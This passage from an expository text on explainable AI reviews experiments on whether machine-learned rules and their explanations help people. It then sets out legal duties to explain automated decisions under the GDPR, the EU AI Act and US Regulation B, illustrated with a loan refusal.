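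These steps can conflict. Every statement about uncertainty or scope makes the answer longer, and Liao and colleagues point out that a compact explanation may have to be less complete. They add that a layperson may accept a somewhat less faithful explanation if it is shorter. That tradeoff seems unwise if she may want to contest the decision, and it is rarely necessary when the program has a derivation, because the program can leave out some steps without changing the others.

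### Explaining to the program

People can also give explanations to a program. In argument-based machine learning, which Možina and colleagues described in 2007, experts give reasons for individual cases, and the program must learn rules that are consistent with those reasons.

Suppose such a program learns from a bank's past decisions. It looks for a case that its rules keep getting wrong and finds Omar, whom the bank refused a loan despite his high income. It shows his file to a loan officer and prompts her for the reason, and she answers that he missed a payment. Any rule that accounts for Omar's refusal must then include the missed payment. The program searches for a counterexample and finds Eva, who also missed a payment but got her loan. The officer explains that Eva's missed payment was eight years ago, and changes her reason for Omar to "missed a payment in the past year". The program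 relearns its rules and moves on to the next case it gets wrong.

The officer doesn't have to write down a complete policy, which she might find as hard as the birdwatcher would. She comments only on the cases where the program needs help, and the rules end up containing reasons that her colleagues recognise. But Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, object that the method doesn't guarantee that users understand the learned rules. Omar, for example, might not understand them because he took no part in the conversation.

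### What people can do after reading a rule

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed in 1988 to judge learning programs partly by what they teach people. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches this to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that a hypothesis's comprehensibility should be judged by whether people can use it correctly.

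Muggleton and colleagues were the first to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in an experiment. They took rules with the same structure as "grandparent" and disguised them as facts about invented chemicals, so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of families. A program called Metagol learned the rules from examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who could read Prolog, the language the rules were written in.

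One group of 22 students first tried to work out the rule from the examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers excluded that student from the scores. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Practice might explain some of this gain. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than 5.24.

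The fairest estimate of the effect therefore compares the two groups before the first had seen the rules. In later work, the researchers write this effect as

$$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{unaided}}$$

where *C* is the average score of people who have or haven't received the explanation. It is positive if the explanation helps and negative if it does harm. Here it is 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points. Putting the excluded student back would raise the unaided average only to about 2.0.

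The unaided score is suspiciously low, however, because five of the seven questions asked whether something was true, and guessing on those would give about 2.5 points. Many students probably answered "don't know", and the rules may have made them more willing to answer as well as better able to. Even so, 4.33 is far above the score expected from guessing. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they couldn't have found themselves, at least if they have had training in logic.

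An earlier experiment in the same paper tested one of the editing steps described above. In it, 78 students read rules for four family relations, sometimes with an added concept that meant "parent". For "great-grandparent", the addition cut the definition from eight rules to three. The added concept appeared to help only in the hardest condition, where meaningless codes replaced all the familiar names and nobody had asked the students to think about the meaning first. Even there, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

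Recognising the relation seemed to matter more. Students who correctly named the relation "ancestor" scored 5.75 out of seven on that problem, while those who gave a wrong name scored 3.08. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that the causation could be reversed, since working through the questions may have helped students find the name.

In 2019, Lage and colleagues timed people using rule sets that were complex in different ways. Newly defined concepts slowed readers the most, longer rule sets also slowed them, and repeated terms mattered less. Together, the two studies suggest that a broader concept helps when the reader already knows it, as with "person", but may hinder more than it helps if she has to learn a definition first.

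The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues summarise an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats tested. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared rules that each stand alone with an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. A reader of the tenth rule in such a list has to keep nine failed conditions in mind. People described the meaning of the stand-alone rules three times as accurately.

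### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to university students, German schoolchildren and online workers, and saw no consistent effect. Most of the adults already played well. The researchers then disguised the game by rearranging the board. In the resulting Island Game, a player wins by holding all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource.

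A learning program produced rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Under the two-move rule, the player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two marks in a line whose third place is empty. Under the three-move rule, the player makes a move that creates exactly one pair, then looks ahead to the opponent's reply and applies the two-move rule to the resulting position.

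All participants chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine others and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During practice, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group also saw explanations in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores at the start, 29 in each group:

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
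| Win in one move | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Better results than without explanations (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Performance fell after the explanations (*p* = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation is useless if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. This fits the one-move positions, where a player only has to look for the winning territory. An explanation is harmful if its rules come from too large a space of possible rules for people to search. The researchers estimate the size of that space as

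$$m^n\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

for *n* rules, where *m* is the number of templates that a rule can follow, *p* the number of basic concepts and *j* the largest number of conditions in a rule. For the Island Game, *m* = 4, *p* = 2 and *j* = 2. That gives about a thousand possibilities for two rules, a million for four and 34 billion for the seven that the three-move strategy needs. Participants' own descriptions of their strategy suggested that the online workers could cope with two rules and a small group of students with four. A player who has picked up only part of a seven-rule strategy may do worse than one who relies on common sense.

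The explanation is plausible, but this experiment can't confirm it, because the researchers derived the limits of two and four rules from the same participants whose results the limits are supposed to explain. They also left out people whose initial scores were unusually high or low, so the harm might not extend to experts or complete beginners. Still, the experiment shows that developers can't assume a true and readable explanation is harmless.

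Teaching in stages may help people understand longer rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that explanations that built on each other helped people rediscover merge sort, a method that sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. A course of lessons is reasonable for someone who will use a system every day, but not for a passenger or a loan applicant.

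### Explanations that language models write

The researchers had written the templates for these explanations by hand, which takes expert effort for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, replaced the templates with language models. Their system is closer to neurosymbolic than the earlier programs were, because a logic program supplies the knowledge and neural networks put it into words.

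Participants had to find a fault in an electric circuit. With eight possible locations, a test that separates four from the other four gives one bit of information, while a test that singles out one location gives only 0.54 bits on average. Participants therefore learned to choose the test that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. They then had to apply this strategy to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

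Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations from the language models and 42 read short ones by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly in any subject in the planned comparison. With groups this small, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first trial, readers of the expert texts did much better on the circuits than people without explanations, while readers of the language models' texts did not. This result needs to be tested in a further study, because the researchers chose the comparison in an exploratory analysis and a single trial is a poor measure of ability.

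Before the experiment, three language models had also rated the explanations. They gave higher marks to the new system's explanations than to the hand-made templates from earlier studies, even though those templates had taught people something. Ai and colleagues note that the raters didn't penalise long texts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may write better explanations, but a developer would still have to test those explanations on people, because a high mark from another model is evidently no substitute.

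### Why trust is the wrong measure

Many studies use questionnaires to ask participants whether they trust a system or find its explanations satisfying. A review cited by Zhang and colleagues found that these were among the main topics. Trust and satisfaction can both rise without people making better decisions.

Suppose a system gives advice on 100 choices between two options, and the advice is right in 80 of them. Since there are only two options, a user who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision. The researchers now add explanations:

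| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 4 |
| All advice accepted | 80 | 92 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Acceptance rises from 80 to 92, but users accept six more pieces of right advice and six more pieces of wrong advice, so correct decisions stay at 80, the same number users would get by always following the system. Users also catch fewer of the system's mistakes, rejecting only 20% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. A developer might still report the higher acceptance as a success.

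A better explanation might even reduce acceptance. If users accepted 68 pieces of right advice and four of wrong advice, acceptance would fall to 72, but they would make 84 correct decisions, 68 by accepting right advice and 16 by rejecting wrong advice. Mueller and colleagues therefore count justified mistrust as a good outcome of an explanation, alongside justified trust.

A 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues compared explanations by rules, explanations by examples and no explanation in a system that gave advice about diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance on the task. Measuring only understanding would have made the rules look helpful, and measuring only acceptance of the advice would have made both kinds of explanation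 look helpful.

People's reports of their own understanding are unreliable too. Mueller and colleagues mention the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They warn that more explanation may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding. They suggest testing knowledge directly, for example by asking users why the system might fail.

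Human oversight doesn't necessarily make up for a system's errors. Scaraggi and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 370 results, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Losses were more likely in decisions than in creative work, and more likely when the AI was better than the person. This doesn't show that explanations caused the losses, but it does mean that a study should compare the team with both the system alone and the person alone.

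### How far the experiments support the argument from context

The philosophical argument was that a good answer depends on the question, the asker and the use. The experiments support the part about use most clearly. In the Island Game, explanations from the same program, in the same style, helped the same people with one kind of position and hindered them with another. Liao and colleagues surveyed experts and ordinary users about what they want from explanations. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) reports that the ranking of the criteria changed with the purpose of the explanation, whatever the field of application. The survey measured people's opinions about what would help them, which are weaker evidence than a change in performance.

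There is also some evidence that the reader's background matters. In a 2024 study, Ehsan and colleagues showed the same explanations to people with and without a background in AI. Both groups put too much faith in bare numbers, but for different reasons. Those with the background thought they could use the numbers to diagnose the system, while the others took them as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand the numbers. So a developer who tests an explanation on colleagues learns little about how customers will read it.

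The evidence on contrasts is mixed. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people understood a system better after reading why it had done something than after reading why it had not done something else. An answer to "why not?" may satisfy the person who asked but give her less idea of how the system usually behaves.

Other results suggest that the quality of an explanation doesn't depend entirely on context. Lage and colleagues found that the same kinds of complexity slowed people down across different tasks and subjects, so some advice about readable rules probably holds for most readers. None of these experiments suggests that context can make a false explanation good.

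These experiments show that a single explanation doesn't suit every task or reader. Their most important gap is that they don't compare an explanation fitted to each user with a well-written general one, so they can't show that the fitting is worth the effort.

There is even less evidence about complete neurosymbolic systems. Stan and colleagues found in their JAIR review that studies with human subjects are scarce. Scaraggi and colleagues likewise consider neurosymbolic systems for teams of people and AI underexplored. Muggleton's students and the Island Game players read rules from purely symbolic learners, which have no extractor that could misread the input. Those experiments therefore can't show whether a user would notice that the car had mistaken a shop sign for a red light.

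### A test plan

Suppose a hospital wants to test the model that recommends referring a patient if it finds an opacity and a fever. Doctors see the recommendation and its derivation, then make the final decision.

Participants should do the task they will do in practice. Many studies instead ask people to predict the model's output from the explanation. Liao and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that results on such simplified tasks are a poor guide to success in real ones. A doctor might correctly predict every referral the model makes and still not know when to overrule it. The test should therefore give her the X-ray, the admission notes and about as much time as she has on a normal shift, and ask her to decide whether to refer the patient. The hospital should also measure how long she takes, because an explanation that adds a minute per patient without improving anything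 wastes her time.

The control group should receive the same recommendations without explanations. If the hospital compared doctors who had both with doctors who had neither, it couldn't tell whether the recommendations or the explanations had made the difference. A third group without any AI is still worth having, to see whether the model helps at all. A computer should assign the doctors to groups at random.

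The cases must include some where the model is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, a random set of 20 patients will contain only about one error. The hospital could include five errors, but doctors might then become more suspicious than they would be in practice. Some errors should come from the extractor, such as a missed opacity that is visible on the X-ray, and others from the rule, such as a patient who needs a referral despite having no fever. A doctor can catch the extractor's errors by comparing the stated concepts with the image, but catching the rule's errors requires medical knowledge that the derivation doesn't contain.

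The hospital should report the results for right and wrong recommendations separately, then weight them by how often each occurs in practice. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 90% to 94% when the model is right, but lower it from 50% to 20% when it is wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the overall share still rises from 88.0% to 90.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the errors do. If the model's mistakes are mostly missed cases of severe pneumonia, the hospital may prefer to leave out the explanations and accept the lower overall share.

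The test also needs about 900 decisions in each group, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 85%. That would be 45 doctors with 20 patients each, but the actual number has to be higher because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

Finally, the hospital needs separate results for each group of users, since an average can conceal opposite effects. In this example, half of the participants are radiologists and half are junior doctors:

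| Correct decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 85% | 90% |
| Junior doctors | 75% | 70% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

The hospital should define these groups before it sees any results, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing the participants afterwards will usually find a group in which the explanation appears to work. Each group also has to be large enough to analyze separately, which roughly doubles the number of participants. If the results looked like those in the table, the hospital could show the derivation to radiologists and test a shorter version on the junior doctors. The full derivation should stay in the log whichever version the doctors see.

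## Meeting legal duties to explain a decision

Law is part of the context of an explanation. It determines who may ask for one, what they must be told and, to some extent, in what form. For example, the law may require a bank that refuses a loan to give the applicant reasons, even if no one has shown that those reasons help. A hospital, by contrast, can drop an explanation that doesn't help its doctors.

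### The phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed the customer, called CK in the court papers, as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". This information indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

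The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more, and the agency replied that the rest was a trade secret. The agency lost in court in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Viennese court said she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have had to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her own.

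The Viennese court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let her give her view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used, and the agency can't avoid explaining its calculation by claiming that it is too complicated.

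The judges compared the word "meaningful" across language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Spanish and Polish ones to significant information, and the English and German words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. Their reading is close to the philosophers' argument from context, since an explanation that CK can't use to contest the decision falls short even if it is true.

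The word "actually" means that the explanation must describe the real assessment, whoever reads it. If equal weighting gave CK a good score and the real assessment gave her a bad one, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the bad one. A bank that explains refusals with a surrogate tree could also easily end up describing a process other than the one that produced the decision.

The Court of Justice also suggested that the agency might comply by telling CK how much different data would have changed the result. This is effectively a contrastive explanation. But the judges left the Viennese court to decide whether it would be sufficient, so a lender can't assume that a contrastive explanation will always be enough.

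A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores in the expert's proposal. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the judges ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

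These rights apply to decisions a machine makes without a person. A lender can't always avoid them by having an employee sign the refusal. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, the credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

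### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness (*New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, from the leasing federation Leaseurope, 2026). Three of the Act's articles matter most here.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but does not require them to record a derivation. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which is the bank in the loan example. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must describe the system's ability to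 explain its output only "where applicable".

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit assessment. If the hospital's X-ray model falls under the Act only as a medical device, patients don't have this right.

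The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. These sections include Articles 12 and 13, which will apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so it formally applies already.

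It probably has almost no practical effect before December 2027. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the provision that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is Article 6, which the EU did postpone. One could reply that Article 86 refers to the annex directly, so that everyone knows which systems it means. But the transitional rule in Article 111 is harder to get around. As the European Parliament and Council amended it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from then on. Deployers count as operators. Any system that a bank uses today is already in service, so on a literal reading the bank doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. (The rule speaks of the date when the whole chapter on high-risk systems applies, although its sections have different dates,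 so a court could still read it differently.)

The transitional rule could also keep older systems outside the Act long after 2027. A bank that installs its model in November 2027 and never redesigns it would have no duty under Article 86. Its lawyers would have to work out whether retraining the network counts as a significant change of design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

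Even in 2028, Article 86 will apply only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If a machine refuses a loan by itself, the applicant can rely on the GDPR. Article 86 is more useful to an applicant whose loan officer considered the system's output before making her own decision. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, the consumer federation BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't mention challenges, but the Court of Justice read this purpose into the GDPR's equally brief wording and may well do the same here.

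### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to meet internal standards or reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help her. The regulation includes a sample form with common reasons to tick, but a lender who ticks the nearest one when the real reason isn't listed does not comply.

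The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. In this respect Regulation B requires less than the GDPR. But Regulation B applies whether or not a machine made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by involving an employee.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues the regulation, said in 2022 that a lender can't use an algorithm so complex that the lender is unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau can withdraw that guidance, but the duty to be specific is in the regulation itself. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including the use of statistical disparities as evidence of discrimination. The proposal did not concern the notice of reasons, so its outcome in 2026 did not affect the duty. A lender should still check the current text, since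 the Bureau has been revising the regulation.

### One refusal, three documents

Clara has an income but no savings or guarantor, and the bank's rule requires an income and at least one of the other two. Suppose the bank counts savings only if they total at least €5,000, and a network reads the documents that applicants upload. For Clara, it gives "income" a probability of 0.97, "savings" 0.06 and "guarantor" 0.02. If the three are independent, the probability that she meets the rule is 0.97 × (1 − 0.94 × 0.98), or about 0.076, so the system refuses her.

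Clara needs a letter that she can act on. Under the GDPR, it could read like this:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer system made the decision from the documents you sent us. It found a regular income, but less than €5,000 in savings and no guarantor. With your income, either €5,000 in savings or a guarantor would have been enough for approval. If our record is wrong, you can send us the missing document. You can also give us your view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

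The letter mentions her income, although it didn't count against her, because she has to know which data the bank used. An American notice could be shorter, giving two principal reasons, insufficient savings and no guarantor, which together form her abductive explanation. The sentence about what would have been enough comes from her contrastive explanations, and Regulation B doesn't require it.

The loan officer who reviews the case and the auditor who checks the bank get different extracts from the same derivation:

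| Reader | Contents | Duty served |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | The letter above | GDPR right to an explanation; in the US, Regulation B; in future, Article 86 if an employee decides |
| Loan officer | The three probabilities, each with the page it came from; the rule in words; the document reader's known weaknesses; a way to correct a concept and run the rule again | GDPR right to have a person review the decision; Article 13 once it applies |
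| Auditor | Time-stamped copies of the documents; versions of the network and rule; probabilities, thresholds and derivation; the letter as sent; any correction and who made it | GDPR duty to give the authority the information it needs; Article 12 once it applies; in the US, record-keeping under Regulation B |

The officer's sheet alone wouldn't satisfy Article 13, which requires general instructions from the provider rather than an account of each case. The officer applies those instructions when she reads the sheet. If the instructions warn that the network often misses savings held at foreign banks, she knows to open Clara's bank statement herself.

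The auditor's file contains much more than Article 12 requires. The letter may be its most important entry, because the trouble in Vienna arose when the agency's account contradicted its real assessment. An auditor who has both the letter and the assessment can quickly compare them. The bank can prevent most such mismatches by generating the letter from the stored derivation instead of running a separate explanation tool afterwards. It also has to keep the file long enough. Regulation B generally requires 25 months for consumer credit, while the AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

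### Whether rules make it easier to comply

None of these laws requires a symbolic system, although supporters of such systems often claim that they make compliance easier. Compliance is judged by what the applicant can understand, not by how the machine works. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and Article 86 mentions no method at all. The commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to select reasons by various methods. For example, a lender with a points system may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant.

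In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a list of technologies to the Act, with one code for symbolic and expert systems and others for machine learning on different kinds of data, such as text and images. The list only records which kinds of system an assessment body is competent to examine. It doesn't give symbolic systems an easier path to approval, and the maker of a neurosymbolic medical device may need a body that is competent in both symbolic AI and machine learning.

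Rules still have advantages. The bank can log the reasons for Clara's result when it decides, and it can compute, rather than guess, what would have changed that result. Clara can apply the rule to her own data and check the answer by hand. CK couldn't do this, which is why the expert wanted her to see a year's worth of scores. Clara can also dispute "savings: no" as a separate statement. The Court of Justice pointed out that people can check the accuracy of their data through their right of access to the data themselves, and that data generated by the company can be personal data too. If the network overlooked €7,000 in Clara's account, she can probably demand that the bank correct the savings entry.

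A long derivation loses some of these advantages. If the bank had 300 rules and sent Clara every step, it would be giving her the kind of explanation the judges said was not enough. A bank with an ordinary network can also comply in simple cases, by running Clara's application again with a guarantor added and reporting the new result. That report is accurate however the network works inside. But this bank has to do more work to find out which changes matter.

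The bigger danger is that a concept's name may not match what the network detects. Suppose the network reports "no savings" for every statement from one online bank, because few of that bank's customers got loans in the past. Clara has her account there and really has no savings, so the letter looks right to her, to the officer and to anyone who audits the derivation. Two years later she has saved €5,000, applies again and gets the same letter. The first letter was wrong too, because savings shown on that bank's statements would never have helped her. Every step in the lender's log was valid, but the lender had not explained the procedure it actually applied. It would probably also have breached Regulation B, because the factor that counted against her was her choice of bank.

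The auditor can't find this fault by rereading the log, so she has to compare the concept extractor's output with people's labels. Any concept extractor needs this check, but here she has to do it separately for each bank that issued the statements. She should also change the balance to €5,000 in copies of the statements and run them through the whole system to test the promise in the letter.
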